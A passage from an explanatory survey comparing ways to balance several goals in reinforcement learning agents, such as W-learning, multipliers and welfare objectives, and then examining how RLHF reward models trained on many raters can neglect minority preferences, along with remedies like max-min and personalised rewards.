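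where λ, called a multiplier, is a weight that the algorithm adjusts. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the multiplier rises while the agent violates a constraint and falls once the agent meets it. The designer specifies the outcome, and the algorithm searches for the weight.

No fixed weight works for the patrolling robot, because it switches from never patrolling to always patrolling at a weight of 200 points per fire. In *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) show that for some problems with several floors, no weighted sum of rewards produces the right policy. They solve this by adding the multipliers to the state and continuing to update them while the agent acts.

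Suppose the robot's value for a fire starts at 195. It rises by 10 after a day without patrols and falls by 10 after a day spent only on patrols. The robot cleans on the first day, patrols on the second because the value is now 205, and keeps alternating. Over time it catches half the fires.

In W-learning, unlike with a multiplier, a sub-agent's strength doesn't grow while it waits. Humphrys intended this. He discusses a model by the ethologist Lorenz in which pressure builds up behind a frustrated behaviour until the animal performs it even when it is irrelevant, and he agrees with Tyrrell that this is a flaw. A multiplier grows only while there is a measured shortfall, which is a better basis for increasing a goal's influence than waiting alone. But if the robot can't reach the minimum set for a goal, the shortfall never ends, and the multiplier can grow until that goal dominates all the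 others.

A single multiplier also applies the same penalty in every state. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* points out that guaranteeing safety in every state would in theory require a separate multiplier for each one. A central learner would then have to learn as many strengths as W-learning does on full states.

### Remembering what each goal has received

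A learner that maximises a sum can ignore past rewards, because they add the same amount to every option. With the other formulas, the best action can depend on past rewards. Siddique and colleagues give an example in which an agent has already collected (10,0). One action would add (0,10), for a total of (10,10), and another would add (5,5), for a total of (15,5).

| | Add (0,10) | Add (5,5) |
|---|---|---|
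| Gini welfare of the new rewards alone | 2 | 5 |
| Total, including past rewards | (10,10) | (15,5) |
| Gini welfare of the total | 10 | 7 |

The second action looks fairer only if we ignore the past. Fan and colleagues show that forgetting the past can greatly reduce Nash welfare. In their example, chance gives 1 point to one of n people, and the agent then gives 1 point to everyone except one person of its choice. An agent that remembers who received the first point can leave that person out, so everyone ends up with 1 point and Nash welfare is 1. An agent that acts only on the current state has to guess whom to leave out. If it guesses wrong, somebody ends up with nothing and Nash welfare is 0, so its average Nash welfare is 1/n.

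Fan and colleagues store a separate Q-value for each goal instead of adding running totals to the state. They then choose the action with the highest welfare, calculated from the rewards so far plus the predicted future rewards. For a house robot with five goals, such a table would have 54 million entries, five times as many as for a single reward.

They prove that these Q-values converge, but not that the resulting policy is the best one. The predictions assume that the agent will ignore past rewards in its later choices, so they can underestimate what the agent could achieve.

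No efficient algorithm is likely to remove this limitation completely. Fan and colleagues prove that maximising the average Nash welfare of individual runs is at least as hard as dividing indivisible items among people to maximise Nash welfare. Even getting arbitrarily close to the best answer is computationally intractable in general. Maximising the Nash welfare of average returns is much easier, but the robot that tosses a coin each morning and leaves one goal at zero every day would still score well. The designer can instead use limits to protect a goal in every run. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) adds one running total per limit to the state and penalises any run that breaks a limit.

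### How well do these learners work?

*FairDICE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) trained an agent to reach three goals in a grid of four rooms, using only 300 recorded runs of random behaviour. When the agent maximised the sum of the rewards for the three goals, it favoured the nearest goal.

| | Random behaviour | Maximise the sum | Maximise Nash welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total return | 0.024 | 0.086 | 0.082 |
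| Jain's fairness index | 0.710 | 0.500 | 0.996 |

Jain's index is 1 when all the goals have equal returns, and it would be 1/3 here if one goal received everything. Nearly perfect balance reduced the total by only about 5%, but it could reduce the total by much more in a world where the goals conflict more.

They also give a small example of why the algorithm has to adjust the weights as it learns. One action earns (1,4) and another earns (3,1). Nash welfare of the average returns is highest when the agent takes the first action 58% of the time, which earns (1.83, 2.75). The corresponding Nash welfare weights are the reciprocals of these returns, 0.545 and 0.364. If a designer fixes these weights in advance, both actions score exactly 2, so the learner has no reason to choose the 58% mixture over any other.

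Siddique and colleagues built three learners that each use one network to cover a whole range of preference weights. They tested the learners on balancing two endangered species, gathering three resources and advertising seven products. All three were trained to maximise Gini welfare, and they scored higher on it than the existing methods in every test.

A more independent measure is hypervolume, the size of the region of outcomes that at least one of a learner's policies matches or beats. In resource gathering, the best existing method scored 17.5 (in units of 100,000). The basic Gini learner scored 16.9, the version with a memory of past rewards 20.4, and the version that could also act at random 24.4. In advertising, the best existing method scored 10.55 and the best new one 10.62, a difference far smaller than the new method's uncertainty of more than 2.

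Max-min can remain practical even with many goals. *Intersectional Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Large State and Constraint Spaces* (Eaton, Hussing and colleagues, 2025) presents algorithms that maximise the reward of the worst-off group. They remain efficient with exponentially many groups if the problem is small enough to store in a table, or if the groups have enough structure.

This is good evidence that a central learner can protect small goals, but the experiments compared central learners only with each other, not with competing sub-agents. A better objective also doesn't help a learner that has never seen a fire, or whose network can't detect smoke. The main argument for sub-agents is therefore that they make learning easier and the system easier to run and change.

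### Memory, messages and restrictions

Humphrys calculated that a table of 10.8 million values for the house robot's single learner would take 40 megabytes, which was impractical on his machine. His eight sub-agents needed only 1,440 Q-values in total.

Forty megabytes is easy to store now, but the robot would still have to visit every combination several times, and the number of combinations grows quickly. Sensing the direction of two more kinds of object would make the single table 100 times as large, while adding two sub-agents, each sensing one of the new objects, would add only 180 values. A neural network avoids storing the whole table, but it can lose rare goals because the goals share parameters.

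Decentralised designs need more messages while the robot is running. In ordinary W-learning, each of the eight sub-agents sends one action and one W-value per step, for a total of 16 numbers. The highest-total rule and the smallest-worst-loss rule need every sub-agent's value for all nine actions, or 72 numbers. Negotiated W-learning needs one action and seven losses in each round, and it usually takes two or three rounds.

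Humphrys compared twelve methods by what they require. Only the single Q-learner and hierarchical Q-learning need a global reward. Both also need some component that uses the full state, as do the versions of W-learning that store W-values for full states. Negotiated W-learning, the highest-total rule and the two loss-minimising rules can work with partial states, but the sub-agents must share the same actions.

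Three methods avoid all of these requirements: the highest-single-value rule, W-learning on partial states and Collective W-learning on partial states. Humphrys concludes that there is "no free lunch" in decentralisation. The highest-single-value rule loses opportunism. W-learning on partial states keeps opportunism but loses accuracy because its W-values are averages, and Collective W-learning is even less accurate.

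The house robot could avoid both drawbacks by using Negotiated W-learning, because its sub-agents all had the same set of actions. The choice would be harder for a robot with a separate arm and camera.

### Adding, removing and tracing goals

To add a goal to a decentralised robot, the designer trains one new sub-agent and sets its strength. The other sub-agents keep their Q-values, and under Negotiated W-learning they have nothing to relearn. A single learner trained on a fixed sum of rewards has to relearn its values when a goal is added. A learner like the one Siddique and colleagues describe can respond to new priorities without retraining, but only among the goals it was trained on.

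This makes sub-agents a convenient way to add protection against rare dangers. In *The general form of a Society of Mind based on Reinforcement Learning*, Humphrys imagines specialists that watch for disasters while a more careless sub-agent controls the robot. A specialist has low W-values almost everywhere and takes over only near the danger, which it may detect with a sensor that the main sub-agent lacks. However, it is hard to learn the right W-value for a disaster that hasn't happened yet.

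Removing a sub-agent can be harmless if another has learned the same skill. The less efficient one stops competing while the better one is in control. If the designer removes the better one, the less efficient one starts to measure losses again and takes over. Humphrys considers this overlap useful as a back-up, although an engineer would normally avoid it as wasteful. There is no such back-up if only one sub-agent can serve the goal.

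W-learning also makes single actions easy to trace, since the designer can record which sub-agent won and what the others lost. This record explains less about behaviour over many steps. The designer couldn't have learned from a list of winners, for example, that one house robot relied on its wandering sub-agent to reach the plug. A central learner with a separate prediction for each goal provides similar information, and it predicts what the whole robot will actually do.

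### Planning across several goals

Central learning has a clearer advantage when the order of goals matters. In the earlier example with two fires and a piece of dirt, a single learner with accurate values would have reached both fires, while W-learning reached only one. Q-decomposition can also plan the whole sequence, but it loses the memory savings.

Humphrys proposed an intermediate design in which one sub-agent can give another an order. In Ant World, the food sub-agent can't find the nest, so under W-learning it has to stop competing, but it can't ensure that the nest sub-agent wins. Letting it order the nest sub-agent to take the ant home would make the sequence explicit. The two sub-agents would then need 544 stored values, compared with 261 for ordinary W-learning and 1,620 for a single sub-agent that senses everything relevant to food.

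Centralised designs can also offer broader guarantees. Under ideal conditions, Q-learning finds the best policy for its reward, and methods with floors can guarantee each goal a minimum average return. W-learning's guarantee covers only the losses from a single decision, so it doesn't ensure a minimum for any goal over a day.

### Ordered control in Tyrrell's simulated world

Decentralised designs usually consider every goal at every step, which isn't always worthwhile. Bryson's *Hierarchy and Sequence vs. Full Parallelism in Action Selection* tested this in a simulated world that Tyrrell had built to compare action selection methods. A small animal has to find food and water, escape predators, avoid other hazards, groom, sleep in its den and mate. Its senses are unreliable, and its score is the number of times it mates before it dies.

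Tyrrell compared five designs and recommended a parallel one, in which every element constantly evaluates its relevance. The animal chooses only after combining all the recommendations, so it can select compromises. Bryson's design, Edmund, has a ranked list of drives. At each cycle it attends to the highest-ranked drive whose conditions hold. It can follow a short fixed sequence of actions while still checking for urgent events such as predators. Two of the higher-ranked drives, returning home and looking around, must wait at least five cycles after acting, which gives lower-ranked drives a turn.

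Neither design learned its behaviour. The table shows the average number of matings in four versions of the world, with normal and scarce food.

| World | Edmund | Parallel design | Edmund, scarce food | Parallel design, scarce food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 9.12 | 8.09 | 8.17 | 4.77 |
| Variant 1 | 4.02 | 3.61 | 3.56 | 2.46 |
| Variant 2 | 9.67 | 8.16 | 10.79 | 4.56 |
| Variant 3 | 11.23 | 13.38 | 10.74 | 12.53 |

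Edmund did better in every world except variant 3, where some activities use much less energy. With normal food, its overall lead across all four worlds was not statistically significant, but with scarce food it was clearly ahead. It was also much simpler, with 26 thresholds compared with 264 weights in the parallel design.

Bryson acknowledges that having an existing score to beat was an advantage. She adjusted Edmund after watching its failures, then tried 4,400 random settings of six thresholds, which improved its average by 25%. She used Tyrrell's original code for the other design. The scarce-food results are more convincing because conditions changed for both designs, although Edmund's large lead could still partly reflect its tuning.

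The experiment shows that an agent can do well while ignoring some of its goals for a time, and that a designer may find such an agent easier to get right. It gives little evidence about minority goals, because grooming and sleep mattered only as far as they helped the animal mate. It also isn't evidence against W-learning in particular, because Tyrrell's parallel design combined recommendations differently.

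### Several bodies with several goals each

Central control becomes much harder when there are many bodies to control. In a city with 62 sets of traffic lights, each with three possible settings, there are about 4 × 10²⁹ combinations. *Distributed W-Learning* (Dusparic and Cahill, 2009) gave each set of lights its own learning agent in a simulation of central Dublin. One goal was to reduce waiting for all vehicles. The other was to reduce waiting for buses, which made up 5% of the traffic. Only the agents at the 46 junctions on bus routes had this second goal.

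Each junction has a sub-agent for each of its own goals and another for each goal of each neighbouring junction. This second kind of sub-agent receives a reward whenever the neighbour's own sub-agent for that goal does, so it learns how the local lights affect the neighbour. It doesn't need data on the neighbour's actions, but the junctions have to exchange their current states and rewards at every step.

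Every sub-agent proposes a setting for the local lights and gives it a W-value. The junction multiplies its neighbours' W-values by a cooperation coefficient C between 0 and 1, then uses the setting with the highest resulting W-value. If C is 0.2, for example, the junction uses a neighbour's setting only if its original W-value is more than five times the highest local one.

Dusparic and Cahill simulated 12 hours with about 35,000 vehicles (light traffic) or 60,000 (heavy traffic). The table shows average waiting times with both goals and the best level of cooperation, as a percentage of each alternative's waiting time.

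| Alternative | Cars, light | Cars, heavy | Buses, light | Buses, heavy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lights that adapt their timing to traffic | 17% | 22% | 13% | 24% |
| Best version with one goal | 88% | 78% | 22% | 40% |
| Both goals, no cooperation (C = 0) | 38% | 72% | 32% | 74% |

The bus goal did badly on its own because lights that considered only buses let other traffic build up until it blocked the buses too. Giving a minority goal sole control can therefore harm that goal if it depends on the majority's goal. With both goals in place, buses waited less than cars, partly because Dusparic and Cahill set the reward for clearing buses at 120, compared with 100 for improving general traffic.

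Full cooperation did worse than partial cooperation. The best value of C was 0.2 in light traffic and 0.5 in heavy traffic, so someone still had to tune C for the whole city.

The comparison did not include a central learner for the city. In *Multi-Policy Optimization in Decentralized Autonomic Systems*, Dusparic and Cahill report on their earlier tests of several ways to combine goals in simulated traffic control. Without cooperation between junctions, W-learning did better than merging the goals' states into a single learning process. This supports separate sub-agents even within one junction, but the tests don't show how W-learning compares with a central learner that uses floors or Nash welfare.

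### Choosing a design

A central learner is the better choice if one body has to coordinate its goals over many steps, the designer can train it for long enough, and the goals rarely change. It is especially useful if doing things in the wrong order can cause permanent harm, as with two fires that need the same last step. If the owner can state a minimum for each goal, using those minimums as floors is the most direct way to protect the small goals. Nash welfare or max-min makes more sense if the owner wants balance but can't state a minimum, as long as every goal deserves a substantial share of the robot's time.

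Competing sub-agents are better when each goal depends on only a few sensor readings, the designer expects to add or remove goals, and a lost step rarely does lasting damage. They are also practical when the goals belong to separate bodies that can exchange only local information. If the sub-agents share their actions, Negotiated W-learning is better than ordinary W-learning on partial states.

A designer who has many sensor readings but also needs to guarantee each goal a minimum reward could combine the two approaches. Small sub-agents could learn to pursue the separate goals, while a central arbitrator tracks how much reward each goal has received and strengthens any goal that falls below its minimum. The arbitrator would need to store past rewards and detect when the robot can't reach a minimum.

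## Whose preferences are lost when one reward model is trained on many people?

A house robot's goals usually belong to one owner, who can decide how much each goal matters, but a chatbot serves many people who disagree. Developers usually train the chatbot on a single score fitted to many raters' choices. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes this method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), as the foundational technique of current AI alignment, and all the leading labs use it.

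### From choices to a reward

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, describe the usual three steps. Developers first fine-tune a language model on good example answers. They then show raters two answers to the same prompt, record which one each rater chooses, and train a second network, the reward model, to give every answer a score r. The scores predict choices through the Bradley–Terry formula:

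P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The predicted probability is 50% if the scores are equal and 73% if A's score is 1 higher. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. In the third step, the language model writes answers, and the reward for each is its score minus a penalty for drifting from the fine-tuned model it started as.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the formula's assumptions, including that a single number per answer determines people's choices and that it doesn't matter who is choosing. Most RLHF methods therefore treat disagreement between raters as noise, as *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) points out.

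### Eighty against twenty

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives the example of a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of raters always choose answer A, which leaves the grant out, and 20% always choose answer B, which explains it.

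The best fit predicts that A wins 80% of the time, so r(A) − r(B) = ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. The reward model records nothing else about the disagreement. One indecisive rater who picked A four times out of five would produce the same number, and so would both of these populations:

| Population | Majority's values for A and B | Minority's values for A and B | Average for A | Average for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
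| Mild majority, strong minority | 0.6, 0.5 | 0, 1 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| Strong majority, mild minority | 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.6 | 0.90 | 0.12 |

B is better on average in the first population and A is far better in the second, but the raters in both make the same choices, so more comparisons of this kind would not help. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that even unlimited comparisons don't, in general, reveal which answers have the highest average value.

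If each person were a sub-agent, the smallest-worst-loss rule would select B in the first population, because a low-income student loses 1 under A and a high-income student loses only 0.1 under B. But applying the rule requires knowing those losses. A robot's sub-agents can calculate them from their Q-values, whereas a reward model is trained only on people's choices.

The third step of training makes the result more lopsided. If the starting model writes A and B equally often and the drift penalty has coefficient c, the best policy writes A more often than B by a factor of e^(1.39/c). This factor is 4 when c = 1, matching the 4-to-1 split among raters, but 4¹⁰, or about a million, when c = 0.1. At c = 0.1, low-income students would almost never hear about the grant.

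The 80% is also a share of raters, who may not resemble the users. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that pooling labels from an unrepresentative group of contractors implicitly applies a rule for combining their preferences, which need not reflect society's. A group that is small among the raters could be a majority of the chatbot's users.

### Separate rewards and the worst-off group

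Chakraborty and colleagues made an early formal case against using a single reward. Their impossibility result sets a minimum on how much a group loses when developers train on the pooled reward instead of the group's own. This minimum is proportional to ε(1 − η), where ε measures how distinctive the group's preferences are and η is its share of the feedback. If a group's share falls from a half to a tenth and ε stays the same, 1 − η rises from 0.5 to 0.9 and the minimum loss nearly doubles.

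If 80% of people always choose A and 20% never do, the pooled probability of choosing A is 0.8. That estimate is off by 0.2 for the majority and by 0.8 for the minority. *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (2024) makes the same point and adds that the error for the minority increases as the majority grows.

Chakraborty and colleagues propose a remedy that begins by sorting the raters into groups. Their algorithm starts with several reward models, assigns each rater to the one that best predicts their choices, retrains each model on its raters' choices, and repeats. It then trains a single language model by finding, at every update, the group with the lowest expected reward and improving the language model for that group. This is the max-min objective applied to groups of people instead of the robot's goals.

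The first test of max-min used GPT-2, a small language model, and film reviews. In the training data, 80% of the preferences were for positive reviews and 20% were for short ones. With a single reward, the model wrote positive but long reviews, while with max-min it wrote reviews that were both positive and short. The single reward therefore lost the minority's goal even though the model could have met it with little loss to the majority's.

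A larger test used Tulu2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, and two groups with more directly opposed tastes. GPT-4 simulated the raters. The table shows how often the reward model predicted each group's choices, and how often each group's simulated judge preferred the trained model to the original.

| Training | Accuracy, majority | Accuracy, minority | Win rate, majority | Win rate, minority |
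|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward, 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 56.0% | 52.0% |
| Single reward, 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 57.8% | 44.0% |
| Single reward, 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 54.8% | 48.0% |
| Single reward, 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 55.1% | 45.1% |
| Max-min | – | – | 57.5% | 60.0% |

The reward model predicted the minority's choices less accurately than a coin toss would, even when the majority had only twice as many raters. When the ratio was 10:1, the minority preferred the original model to the trained one.

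The accuracy figures are good evidence of neglect. The win rates come from only 50 prompts, so chance could shift each by about 7 points, although two other pairs of groups showed the same pattern. The comparison also favours max-min because, according to Chakraborty and colleagues, the raters they clustered were evenly split between the groups. Compared with a single reward trained on an even split, max-min did 2 to 8 points better for the second group. The test doesn't show whether the clustering would find a group that made up only one in eleven raters.

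*APPA* (2026) tested a compromise between averaging and max-min on three newer but smaller models, with 0.6 to 3 billion parameters. Averaging the groups' rewards consistently under-served the worst-off groups, while max-min lowered overall alignment. APPA gives more weight to groups whose rewards have been low so far, much as a multiplier strengthens a goal that is below its floor. This raised the worst-off group's alignment by up to 28% compared with averaging, and overall alignment was higher than with max-min in most configurations.

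### How much can the average user lose?

Real raters are less consistent than those in the 80/20 example, and their inconsistency gives some information about how strong their preferences are, since someone who barely prefers A will sometimes pick B. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) gives each person their own Bradley–Terry formula, with values between 0 and 1 and a number β that sets how reliably people choose what they prefer. With β = 4, the high-income students in the first population pick A 60% of the time, while the low-income students pick B 98% of the time. A then wins only 48% of comparisons, and the fitted reward correctly favours B.

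This doesn't always work, because choice probabilities level off as preferences get stronger. The low-income students' preference is ten times as strong, but it moves their choices only about five times as far from 50%. Suppose 17% of users value one special answer at 1 and all others at 0, while the remaining 83% value it at 0 and all others at 0.1. A randomly chosen user comparing any two answers is then equally likely to pick either. The special answer is worth 0.17 on average, about twice as much as any other, but nothing in the data identifies it. If there are many possible answers, every method will usually miss it. Having each user make several comparisons could help, since some users would keep picking the same answer, but standard RLHF ignores such patterns.

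Gölz and colleagues define a training method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average value to the trained model's average value. With β = 4 and one comparison per user, no method can guarantee a distortion below about 2.07. They proved that an alternative called Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) achieves the lowest possible distortion for every β. NLHF looks for a mixture of answers that no other mixture would beat in head-to-head comparisons. RLHF's distortion is at least about twice as high as NLHF's when β is large, and with a drift penalty it can grow exponentially with β.

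In the exponential case, the majority loses. Suppose β = 5 and there are three answers. Of the users, 96% value answer a at 0.2, b at 0 and c at 1, while the other 4% value b at 1 and both a and c at 0. The starting model almost never writes c, so the penalty leaves a real choice only between a and b. Answer a is worth 0.19 on average and b 0.04. But b beats c in 4.6% of comparisons and a beats c in 3.7%, because the minority nearly always picks b over c. If almost all the comparisons involve c, the fitted reward ranks b above a, even though a would win 70% of direct comparisons with b.

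Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, traced the exponential loss to this mismatch between the answers raters compare and the answers the starting model writes. When the two distributions match, RLHF's distortion is within a constant factor of the best possible. Haghtalab co-wrote both papers, and the later one considerably weakens the case that RLHF serves the average user badly.

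It doesn't show that RLHF serves minorities well, because distortion measures only the average. NLHF doesn't protect them either. In the original 80/20 example, A beats B four times out of five, so NLHF would always give A.

### Different answers for different people

A robot's sub-agents have to share one body, but a chatbot can give different answers to different students. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, consider two equally common types of user, each of which values its preferred answer at 1 and the other type's at 0. Giving everyone the same answer, or the same mixture of the two, is worth 0.5 on average, while giving each type its preferred answer is worth 1.

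Their algorithm learns one policy that takes into account a user's groups, which can overlap. For each group, it bounds the distortion relative to the best fixed mixture for that group. They tested it on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated choice per person in the training data. The average distortion for the worst-served group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for NLHF trained on everyone together and 1.12 for serving coffees at random. Training NLHF on the pooled choices therefore improved the overall average but left some groups worse off than random serving would have.

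In a second test, Claude Haiku 4.5 rated six explanations of why the sky is blue while playing 16 personas. The worst group's distortion was 1.07, compared with 1.36 for NLHF. Both tests involved a short list of options, a much easier problem than training a model to write.

The method requires specifying in advance which groups matter and which users belong to them. It also requires more data when groups are small, because its error for each group depends on the number of raters in that group. Guaranteeing the same precision for a group with 1% of users as for the whole population takes about 100 times as many raters.

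Developers often don't know which groups their raters belong to, because the data doesn't record who made each choice. Siththaranjan and colleagues therefore trained reward models to predict a spread of scores for each answer. They used a dataset in which raters judged some answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. An ordinary reward model trained on all the data scored the harmful answer higher for 25% of jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a model into unsafe behaviour. Scoring answers by the bottom 1% of the predicted spread reduced this to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. The spread captured the disagreement without labels showing which criterion raters had used. It doesn't show which users want what, though, so it is more useful for avoiding answers that some people strongly oppose than for personalising answers. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy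 Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* goes further by learning common directions of preference from anonymous choices and then adapting to individual users.

Some decisions have to be the same for everyone. For example, only one patient can receive a particular kidney, however many people have views on who should. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) shows how to maximise total welfare in such cases while limiting the harm to any person or group. The limit works like a floor on a robot's goal, and max-min is a special case of this method.

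### People can lie, and they can be wronged

Raters can exaggerate their preferences, unlike W-learning's sub-agents. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that if raters compare every pair of answers equally often, the fitted reward ranks answers by their average share of wins against all the others. Voting theorists call this the Borda count.

Suppose raters compare A, B and four poor answers that everyone likes least. A beats B in 80% of comparisons and always beats the poor answers, so it wins 96% of the time on average. B beats A in 20% of comparisons and always beats the poor answers, so it averages 84%. Now suppose the 20% of raters who prefer B pretend to like the four poor answers better than A. A's average falls to 80%, which puts B first with its 84%. The majority could reverse this by pretending to like B least, but the reward model would then match nobody's real preferences.

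Wojtowicz and colleagues show that this incentive disappears if the system counts only which option each person prefers on each question, not how strongly they prefer it. However, someone with an urgent need then cannot communicate it. Following the preferences of one randomly chosen person also removes the incentive, and would give B a 20% chance. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) defines a looser standard that lets raters gain slightly by misreporting.

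People, unlike a robot's cleaning goal, also have claims to fair treatment. A low-income student who never hears about a grant has a complaint even if the chatbot's average score is higher as a result. Diamond's argument for tossing a coin is therefore stronger for people than for a robot's goals. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, argues that the central task is to find principles for alignment that people can endorse as fair despite their different moral beliefs. A reward that sums or averages preferences would also need people to endorse it as fair.

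### The case for one reward

Dividing raters among separate reward models leaves each model with less data than a single model trained on everyone. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) says a separate model for every user is infeasible when each provides little data, so personalised methods usually infer a few traits of each user within a shared model.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, compared eight methods on three datasets. In one dataset of eight simulated users, one user agreed with the majority only 33% of the time. The single reward model failed this user, a separate model for each user succeeded, and a shared model with user information partly succeeded. The best method for new users came close to a fully trained individual model after seeing 30 to 300 of their choices, so the shortage of data may be less of an obstacle than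 it seems. But on a dataset of real people's preferences between summaries, where the raters mostly agreed, personalising made little difference.

On the two synthetic datasets with more disagreement, personalising also lowered scores on safety and reasoning tests by up to 20%. Dong and colleagues had started with a reward model trained for safety and reasoning, and further training on one user's preferences weakened both. This is a good reason to keep some standards common to all users. Even *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* says that assuming uniform preferences may be reasonable for factual accuracy and safety.

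Some minority preferences should lose. If 1% of raters want help harassing someone, a model that refuses leaves them the worst-off group, so max-min would train it to satisfy them. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Training on a single reward would probably override the harassers' preferences, but it would also override those of the low-income students, and it would satisfy a harmful majority. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) instead argues for a non-negotiable floor that rules out many preferences people actually have. A developer can combine this floor with either one reward or several.

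The best arrangement may therefore be a common reward for accuracy and safety, with separate rewards for matters where one user's answer doesn't harm anyone else, as in the Pell Grant example. But nobody has shown that this works at scale. According to *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), developers had not yet applied pluralistic methods to widely available models. Most of the experiments discussed here used small models or simulated raters.
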